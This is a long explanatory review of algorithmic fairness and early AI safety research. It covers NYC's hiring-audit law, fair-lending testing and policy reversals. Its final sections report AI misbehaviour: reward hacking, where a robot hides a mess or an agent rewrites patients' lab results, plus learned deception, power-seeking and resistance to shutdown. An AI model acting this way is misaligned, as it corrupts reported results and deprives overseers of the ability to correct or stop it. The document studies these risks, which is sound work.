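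The evidence for the field as a whole is more indirect. Young and colleagues compare fairness research with medicine, where reviews of many clinical trials have linked company funding to results that favour the company. They offer no similar review of fairness papers, but they cite a finding that most AI ethics researchers on the faculty of leading US computer science departments had received money from large technology companies. This shows that the companies had an opportunity to influence research, but not whether they did.

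### Who paid for the conference

FAccT's executive committee commissioned a review of sponsorship after members objected to corporate money. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) gives the conference's accounts for 2022. Sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half of the conference's income, and companies supplied 71% of the sponsorship. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each. Registration fees brought in $187,000, far less than the $336,500 the conference spent on the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and the fee to its parent society.

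Sponsors could not choose papers or speakers, or direct how the conference spent their money. The steering committee, which approved sponsors, was less independent. Of its 72 members, 18 had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference, including seven with ties to Microsoft. Barocas also worked at Microsoft, a conflict the review acknowledges. Even so, the committee voted in 2022 to reject money from Google and Meta. The vote suggests that the companies did not entirely control the conference, although Barocas and Hildebrandt suspected that it mostly reflected which companies had been in the news.

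Giving up sponsors' money would have disadvantaged the people the critics wanted to include. Young and colleagues had asked FAccT to bring in many more activists and advocates. In 2022 the conference spent $270,000 on travel support, accessibility grants, diversity scholarships and a community keynote. Without sponsors, it would have had to cut such spending or raise fees. Foundation grants could not easily replace the money, since campaign groups rely on the same foundations and can't turn to industry instead.

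The review made 22 recommendations, which still awaited approval in August 2023. They included publishing each sponsor's contribution, barring committee members from voting on their own employers or funders, and limiting each sponsor to 20% of total sponsorship. The four largest sponsors of 2022 had each given slightly more than that. The committee's instructions confined the review to sponsorship of the conference itself, so none of the recommendations covered company-funded research such as the Pymetrics audit.

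### Dismissals and team cuts

Researchers employed by companies had less protection than the conference did. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, a technology central to Google's business. Gebru said Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper had ignored relevant research. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had co-written the history of test fairness, for what it called violations of its code of conduct.

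Young and colleagues describe the episode as an attempt by Google to censor research critical of its business. The attempt did not stop FAccT from publishing the paper in March 2021. But the company had lost both leaders of a prominent team within three months, and other employees could infer that criticising a major product was risky. Google's control over their jobs was enough to have this effect, without any influence over a fairness metric or a conference committee.

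More cuts followed. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team that November, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. By March 2023 Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, though it kept a central Office of Responsible AI. The cuts suggest that the companies considered this work dispensable when money was short. They don't prove that managers objected to the teams' findings, because all three companies were also laying off thousands of other workers.

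### Responsible AI inside companies

Fairness work in industry continued after the cuts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products, published up to August 2025. In studies from before 2023, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and some had discovered bias by accident or discussed it informally with colleagues. Later studies describe dedicated jobs, regular testing and written records of how a model behaves. Developers also said toolkits spared them from writing every test themselves, which supports the view that formal measures make action easier.

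More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work too little support compared with building and releasing products. More than 120 also found that the people responsible for it lacked training. In one study from 2023, many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although researchers had known since 2008 that this doesn't work. The available tools focused on a model's outputs and offered little help with earlier choices, such as what to predict.

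Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and people who had already lost their jobs were probably less likely to take part, so the improvement may look greater than it was. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, but its findings on company priorities are not flattering to employers. The authors include Selbst, who led the 2019 critique, and they too recommend treating fairness work as part of a whole organisation rather than as a check on a model's output.

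Public bodies that buy a model often can't do this, because the vendor controls everything except the output. *Fairness Theatre* tested what a college can achieve from that position. The study used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to build a replica of software that predicts which students won't complete their programme, so that advisers can help them. It then applied six published methods for making predictions fairer without changing the model.

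One method nearly eliminated the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised students who would succeed. It also narrowed the gap in how often the model missed students who would not, from 15.5 percentage points to 10.3. But the share of unsuccessful students the model missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men, so far fewer of them would have been offered help. A dashboard that showed only the gaps would have made this look like progress. Another method brought the groups' rates close together by flagging about half of all students, when advisers could handle at most a quarter.

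Two other methods widened the gap between domestic and international students. The research team's versions treated the smallest group, international students, as disadvantaged and changed some of their predictions to "success", although the model was already too optimistic about them. After one of the corrections, the model missed 77% of the international students who went on to fail or leave, up from 56%. Part of the problem was that the formula counts a prediction of success as the "favourable" outcome, even though it removes a student from the adviser's list.

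These were the team's own adaptations, tested on a replica at one college, and there is no evidence that any college has used them in this form. When the team identified the disadvantaged group by its results instead of its size, one of the two methods did narrow the gap, but it still moved errors from some students to others. A college would notice the difference only if it checked which students had dropped off the advisers' lists.

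## What audits, laws and regulators achieved, 2021–2026

Most companies that tested their models for fairness in these years did so by choice, but New York City made one kind of test compulsory. Its Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, requires employers that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions to commission a bias audit, which compares the software's results across groups. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software. US lenders had already worked under anti-discrimination laws for about half a century and had tested their models for much of that time. Neither the hiring law nor the lending laws have done as much for applicants as their supporters hoped. This may be because the metrics were wrong, the authorities enforced the rules weakly, or politicians withdrew their support.

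### What the New York audit computes

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent audit less than a year old, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives the notice period as ten business days.

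The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

The law uses the same calculation as the four-fifths rule but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law also doesn't require employers to check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well.

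Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144*, before the law took effect, that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, it interviews 18% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.11. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which itself became one of the most frequent auditors under the law.

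### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the agency's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by score therefore needs an audit, but another employer leasing the same software does not if it says it gives interviews equal weight. The companies that build the software have no duties under the law, and the city keeps no public register of audits.

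For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. After the researchers checked the results and surveyed the employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is out of scope, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have received an unflattering audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, and the paper's title is its term for that condition. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, cites the study as finding that 5% of covered employers had posted audits, but nobody knows how many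 employers the law covers.

Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said New York City's law on AI hiring tools did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools helps applicants only if human recruiters treat them better than the software did, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters.

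Employers with bad audit results have a good reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used a published audit as evidence could cost much more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, of the tools on the market score below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This evidence is testimony rather than a count, but it is consistent with the suspiciously good published results.

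### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), with 116 audits in 44 reports published by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This share can be much higher than nine out of 386 because a single audit can report many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons involving race, either alone or combined with sex.

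The audits also had problems that changing the threshold wouldn't fix. Most used records of real applicants, but 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when there isn't enough real data. In some cases auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results gave no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell whether any applicants had applied to the company that posted the audit.

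Missing information was more common still. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the calculation left them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and that another *x* applicants did not state their group. If all of them belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between:

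s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

If a group has 100 known applicants, 45 of them selected, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%, the published impact ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't report their group, the first group's true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all 50 belonged to it and were rejected, to 63%, if all 50 belonged to it and were selected. Its ratio could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues found by this method that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that assigning all the missing applicants to one group is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

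An audit with a wider scope can find more using the same ratio. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, covering seven stages from the employer's request to the final shortlist. Men and women did about equally well overall. But for mid-salary jobs the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 the ratio was 0.77. Nobody over 55 appeared in the records, although that age group makes up nearly 16% of the city's workforce. Differences in qualifications or experience may explain some of these gaps, but the data did not include either. The agency also couldn't investigate the software's role in the gaps, because the vendor kept its matching method secret.

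### The state comptroller's findings

New York's enforcement depends on complaints, so an applicant has to know that an employer used a tool, suspect that the law covers it and find the right office. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency's first two years of enforcement and called its system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same 32. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

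The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the city's politics have since become more favourable to enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. His strategy relies on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Local Law 144 remains in force, and New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

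Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and more complete ones, but it can't make an employer give up a tool with a low ratio, because the law doesn't require that. Illinois went further with its Human Rights Act, which since January 2026 has required notice and also banned discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

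### How lenders test their models

Two federal laws, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, forbid lenders to discriminate. Lenders have used statistical models for most of the time since, so their compliance programmes are probably the longest-running attempt to make algorithms fair in practice. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how these programmes work. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the laws described a dedicated fair-lending team.

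The team first rates each model by how directly it affects customers. A model that decides who gets a loan, or at what price, receives the closest scrutiny. Reviewers then check the model's inputs for anything that could act as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic. Some lenders keep colour-coded lists, with red for banned inputs, yellow for those that need more analysis and green for those clearly connected to creditworthiness.

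For the riskiest models, the team then compares results between groups, often using the same kind of ratio as New York. Lenders generally record race only on mortgage applications, so for other products they estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described in a white paper. Interviewees said the CFPB's tacit approval of this method gave many companies a way to test for racial gaps without asking customers their race.

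Many lenders that find a disparity look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity. They usually remove one input, retrain the model, check the results and repeat with the next input. Several interviewees said this no longer works for complex models, presumably because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the best.

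In a hypothetical example, a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The search finds another model that still approves 60% of white applicants but approves 48% of Black applicants, or 60 more per thousand, and is 1% worse at predicting default. The lender can adopt the second model if it tolerates a 2% loss of performance. If it tolerates no loss, it will keep the first and document its reasons in a memo.

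### What examiners add

Workers who suspect discrimination usually have to complain to the EEOC or sue, but financial regulators can examine banks routinely, without suspecting anything, and order them to correct weaknesses before a case reaches court. People interviewed by Black and colleagues said that these examinations influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits did. "We go through fair lending exams all the time," one lawyer said. Lenders search for fairer models and document the search because examiners expect to see it. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry, where no comparable requirement applied, had not seen regular testing there.

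Examiners' habits also limit lenders' fairness testing. The law covers age, national origin and several other characteristics, but lenders concentrate on race and sex because, as one engineer put it, "the regulators are fine with what we're doing". Regulators have never said exactly which test to use or how much model performance a lender should give up for fairness. Some teams took this as permission to experiment with better methods, while others did the minimum. One bank's lawyer said the bank often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it was unclear what the bank would change as a result.

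### Where the lending programmes fall short

Business executives decide whether to adopt a fairer model, with advice from the fair-lending team. They can reject it as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Some insist that an alternative perform exactly as well as the original. One specialist found this inconsistent, since the same lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before they retrain it.

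Lawyers' caution makes the search harder. Besides avoiding disparate impact, lenders must avoid disparate treatment, which means basing decisions on race or another protected characteristic. Many therefore keep racial data away from the people who build models, and some withhold the test results too. One engineer described builders who had to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Another lender gives builders an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can use it, so that they can't reconstruct the racial data through repeated use. Many methods in the fairness literature use such data during training, so lenders consider them legally risky, although Black and colleagues think that view is mistaken.

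The law requires lenders only to justify disparities by a legitimate business need, not to eliminate them. One lender treats a model as low-risk if the gap in its predictions is no wider than the historical gap in default rates. Several interviewees described defensive paperwork, and one engineer said many institutions want "a credible performance" of searching for alternatives.

These accounts are good evidence of what large lenders do, and people who criticise their own employers probably aren't embellishing. The study shows that regulation led to testing and, at some firms, to fairer models. But the sample leaves out small lenders and state regulators, and the study doesn't measure how much borrowers gained or how many applicants got loans because of the tests.

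### Narayanan's verdict

Narayanan is more pessimistic and considers the movement as a whole "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He attributes this failure to the idea of fairness itself, which compares people with one another and so leaves out what an institution owes to all of them. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, he argues, courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that are hard to understand or challenge.

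Narayanan's main example is hiring software. He knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, which scores video interviews, digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf to a video made its score much higher. Software like that could treat every racial group alike and still fail to predict job performance. Employers use such tools mainly for retail and call-centre jobs, so the indignity falls on people with low incomes, which no metric computed within a single system will show. Narayanan describes "a bandage for a bandage", in which automation distracts employers from a hiring process that doesn't work and fairness audits then distract everyone from the automation.

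He groups the cases where the approach fails according to the underlying problem. In some, a disparity is a symptom of a broken institution, such as a welfare system that doesn't relieve poverty. Adjusting the algorithm doesn't change the institution, which takes a separate reform movement.

Several governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often using flawed data and giving them no chance to appeal. One such system contributed to a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Organisations have been less willing to provide appeals than to correct statistical gaps, partly because appeals need staff, which automation was meant to reduce.

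The remaining cases are political disputes. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in some neighbourhoods, and journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one of them. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. How far a company should go to offset the effects of past segregation depends on values, and Narayanan argues that the public has to settle such questions. He faults fairness advocates for presenting their answers as technical and doing too little to persuade people.

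Narayanan also grants some successes. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, though he cites an outside evaluation of the change as a reason for caution. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women. Police in the UK altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action. He calls the movement's persistence in applying that pressure a notable achievement.

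Narayanan bases his judgment of "minimally effective" on examples. He doesn't count the cases in each group or estimate how much harm the movement prevented, and prevention is easy to miss because no scandal follows when a lender quietly replaces a model. The lending programmes are a partial counterexample, since they made testing routine across an industry. His criticism of hiring audits is stronger, and it is supported by the example of New York, which created a market for audits without requiring any evidence that the tools work.

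### Would another approach have done better?

Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether fairness work prevents deeper reform or just fails to bring it about. For it to have prevented reform, campaigners must have had a realistic chance of winning something larger, and fairness work must have drawn away the support they needed. The best evidence that this happened comes from hiring, where vendors advertised their bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of their tools' validity. The evidence from criminal justice suggests that it didn't happen there, because civil-rights groups kept opposing pretrial risk tools while researchers refined the metrics.

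Rival movements have not obviously done better. Narayanan describes the results of institution-specific campaigns, such as criminal-justice reform, as mixed. He also argues that fairness measures met resistance because Americans broadly dislike redistribution. That dislike is at least as great an obstacle to rebuilding welfare or housing policy, which would redistribute far more than a change to a lending model.

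The case is better for procedural rights and tests of validity. A right to appeal helps anyone who faces a wrong decision, so it doesn't depend on agreement about group equality. A requirement to show that hiring software works would have removed the worst products even if they performed equally badly for every group. Measurement can help here too. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. People considered even short detention so harmful that, by Stevenson and Mayson's calculation, no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. That result bears directly on whether courts should detain people based on a forecast at all, a question that comparing error rates can't settle.

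A movement that had prioritized appeals and validity would therefore probably have protected more people from bad hiring software and false accusations of fraud. But companies resist appeals because of the cost, so such a movement would still have needed the same laws and regulators that fairness advocates struggled to obtain.

### The political reversal

In 2017 the researcher Solon Barocas warned that many fairness efforts might amount to affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance once people saw them that way. Such resistance became US policy from early 2025. An executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and described liability under them as unconstitutional. The order left the underlying statutes in place because a president can't repeal them by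 order.

In lending, such a change took effect quickly. Even before the order, the CFPB had announced in a memo that it would not pursue cases of bias "based solely on statistical evidence", which, according to Black and colleagues, essentially ended its review of potential disparate impact. The bureau later removed disparate-impact liability from its credit regulation. Borrowers can still sue, because courts have consistently found that the credit law itself prohibits disparate impact, but interviewees had said that lawsuits worried them less than examiners did. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines extended the same policy to employment.

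A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's output. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order covers only federal purchases, so it doesn't alter the duties of employers or banks. But it gives companies that sell to the government a reason to avoid some adjustments that fairness advocates had asked for.

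Other governments also moved away from algorithmic fairness. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

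The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. These duties go well beyond fairness metrics and are closer to what Narayanan recommends. This broader approach did not prevent a loss of political urgency, and the duties have also been delayed. Galdón-Clavell reports that in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to move the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

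### Metrics, enforcement or politics

Lost political support cannot be the main reason for New York's weak results, because the comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and the federal order came only in the last few months of that period. The city was also enforcing its own law, and the failings were mundane, such as misdirected calls and unused checklists. The federal retreat might even encourage employers to publish, since a low ratio is now less likely to attract a federal investigation, though it could still lead to private lawsuits.

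Bad metrics partly explain the record. The median rule can hide a gap among the top candidates, and missing data can turn a failing ratio into a passing one. Even perfect enforcement would not fix these faults. But lenders use similar ratios and estimated racial data, and they test far more consistently than New York's employers appear to. The most important difference is that examiners visit lenders and can demand to see their testing.

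The weak duty in New York's law also explains part of the difference, alongside the other three explanations. A lender that finds a disparity has to justify it and is expected to look for an alternative, while a New York employer only has to publish the number. Even an excellent inspector could not require more than that.

Political support mattered most in lending after 2025. The formulas and the statute had not changed, but the examinations that had motivated lenders' fairness work were largely gone. Lenders may continue that work out of habit or fear of a future administration, but the people Black and colleagues interviewed were doubtful. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

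New York is now moving in the opposite direction. It has a commissioner willing to enforce the law and a larger budget, but the audit is unchanged. If the agency starts to find and penalise violations and applicants still fare no better, weak enforcement will no longer adequately explain the lack of improvement.

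## AI safety enters machine learning, 2016–2022

When ProPublica reported on COMPAS in May 2016, most academics dismissed the fear that people might lose control of advanced AI. The few people who took it seriously worked mostly outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to study the problem, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularised a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything it can reach into them. Academics considered such work "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

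The fear is that a capable system with a badly chosen goal might gather power and resist correction even though nobody programmed it to, because power helps achieve almost any goal and a system that is switched off can't achieve any. Two papers, published in 2016 and 2021, turned this concern into lists of problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, but each left out part of the concern.

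### The cleaning robot

A month after the COMPAS article, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated AI safety as a problem of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which could lead to imprecise speculation. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

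They described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera or covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
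- **Safe exploration:** it may experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and then uses them in an office.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the system the wrong objective. Oversight is difficult when checking the right objective takes too many resources to do often. Unsafe exploration happens while the system learns, and distributional shift happens when its surroundings change.

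Each problem came with suggestions for experiments. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for changing its surroundings:

reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here d(s, s₀) is the distance between the present state of the room and its original state, and λ sets the size of the penalty. But this robot would also resist changes made by other people, since a colleague who moves a chair increases the distance. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This comparison fails when doing nothing is dangerous, as when the robot is holding a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer represents the room, since a spinning fan can count as never changing or as constantly changing.

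Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent's influence. An existing metric called empowerment measures, in bits, how precisely an agent can control its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent penalised for empowerment might even break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. These examples show that safety researchers already understood, three years before the formalism trap had a name, how a formula can miss the concept behind it.

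"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) kept the central idea of the paperclip story, that a system can pursue its stated objective perfectly and still do great harm. It left out extinction and said little about systems that resist their designers. It briefly mentioned research on agents that let people switch them off, calling it "an interesting problem in its own right". Near the end, the paper listed fairness as a related topic, along with privacy and security, which linked fairness research to AI safety from the start.

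The gain was considerable, because a student could immediately test a side-effect penalty in a simulated room. Amodei and colleagues openly assumed that the same basic difficulties would matter more as systems became more powerful, so that work on small accidents would also help with large ones. Whether much was lost depends on that assumption. It is plausible for reward hacking, since the agent that rewrote patients' lab results to fill its quota did much the same as a robot that hides a mess. It is less plausible for a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because a researcher could solve all five problems for the cleaning robot without encountering that behaviour.

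### What academics were ready to hear

Five years later, two of the six authors helped write a second list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) named four problems. Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. Monitoring means detecting misuse, hidden flaws and unexpected abilities. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, although many values are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, for instance by finding weaknesses in other software or improving the forecasts that political leaders rely on.

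Hendrycks and colleagues argued for urgency mainly with examples from engineering. They cited a military report which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in its development. They also described how Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, which led to two crashes and 346 deaths. They introduced deception with another familiar example, Volkswagen's cars that could evade emissions tests, and suggested that an advanced AI agent might likewise learn to deceive people because deception wins their approval. They mentioned power-seeking in a sentence about unintended goals.

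In their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues applied Goodhart's law to people as well as machines. They gave the example of an AI agent that earned a high score in a boat-racing game while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. They also wrote that some academics chase citation counts at the expense of useful research.

They saw a similar danger in work on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. Most researchers studied attackers who could make only a tiny change δ, with a size limit:

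‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

In research on adversarial robustness, ε limits how much an attacker can alter an input, for example the brightness of any pixel in an image. The limit makes defences easy to compare, but few real attackers have to stay within it. Criminals don't need their malware to look almost identical to a harmless file, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that simplified problems help research, but warned against concentrating too heavily on any one. Critics had found this kind of narrowing in fairness research. But machine-learning researchers had studied robustness long before they linked it to loss of control, so safety researchers inherited the narrow definition along with the topic.

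The lead author, Hendrycks, later co-wrote a post about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible. According to the post, much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The post then covers many of the same research areas in terms of existential risk.

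The first area is now "power-averseness", or training models to avoid gaining more power than they need. The post warns that misaligned, power-seeking models could permanently disempower humanity. It gives the area its highest importance rating and reports that only a handful of people work on it. The 2021 paper argues that honest models help people decide when to trust or override a system, whereas the post argues that honesty prevents a model from hiding its plans until people can no longer stop it.

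Hendrycks publicly explained this choice of emphasis. The paper also listed "long-term and long-tail risks" among its concerns. Even so, someone who read only the paper could spend years on robustness without learning its authors' main reason for wanting the work done, and would have trouble judging which results served that purpose. Chouldechova's paper, by contrast, had included both the mathematics and a warning that fairness is more than a statistical concept.

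### The vocabulary meets real failures

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested three of the five problems from 2016 against real incidents. For safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida because the software couldn't distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk.

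The US National Transportation Safety Board examined human oversight of the vehicles as well as these technical errors. Uber's driver had been looking at a phone. Managers rarely reviewed the recordings they had of drivers' behaviour, and the board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have taken over at any time but relied too heavily on the automation, and the car did not effectively check that drivers were paying attention. Both vehicles had a form of human oversight, but it failed because of how people used it.

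Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, for which Netflix released customers' viewing records so that outsiders could improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to identify people in the data. Customers sued, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. The definition of an accident in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumes that the designer would want to avoid the harm, but Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the contest without a law protecting video records, because the company benefited from releasing the data.

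Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that IBM built with its Watson system for a Texas hospital. The hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles, which often made its advice too general to be useful. It also adapted poorly to new evidence. In 2018 regulators approved a cancer drug after a study of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The hospital had already abandoned the tool by then, according to a 2017 article that Raji and Dobbe cite, although they seem to suggest that this episode was the reason.

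Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety research concentrates on what a developer controls, such as reward and training, while real failures involve managers, users and people with no say in the design. The crashes support this conclusion well. An engineer who followed the 2016 list would try to improve the car's detection of pedestrians, but the investigators' findings suggest that managers also need to watch their drivers. The Netflix case is weaker evidence, because a company that knowingly accepts a harm has not had an accident in the 2016 paper's sense. Three hand-picked cases also can't show how often the technical vocabulary is enough. Past failures are a poor test of a list that was meant partly for more capable systems. Raji and Dobbe left out reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had expected to become dangerous only as agents became more sophisticated.

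### Fairness as a model for governance

By 2020 fairness was an established part of machine learning, and some people who worried about extinction saw it as an example to follow. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) rated ten fields on how much new research would help prevent disasters on the scale of human extinction. Critch, who called the scores "entirely subjective", also scored the fields for neglect, where a high score means that technical progress fell far short of what was needed.

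| Research area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability (making models' reasoning understandable) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of agents and decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 |
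| Training several agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Preference learning (teaching models what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
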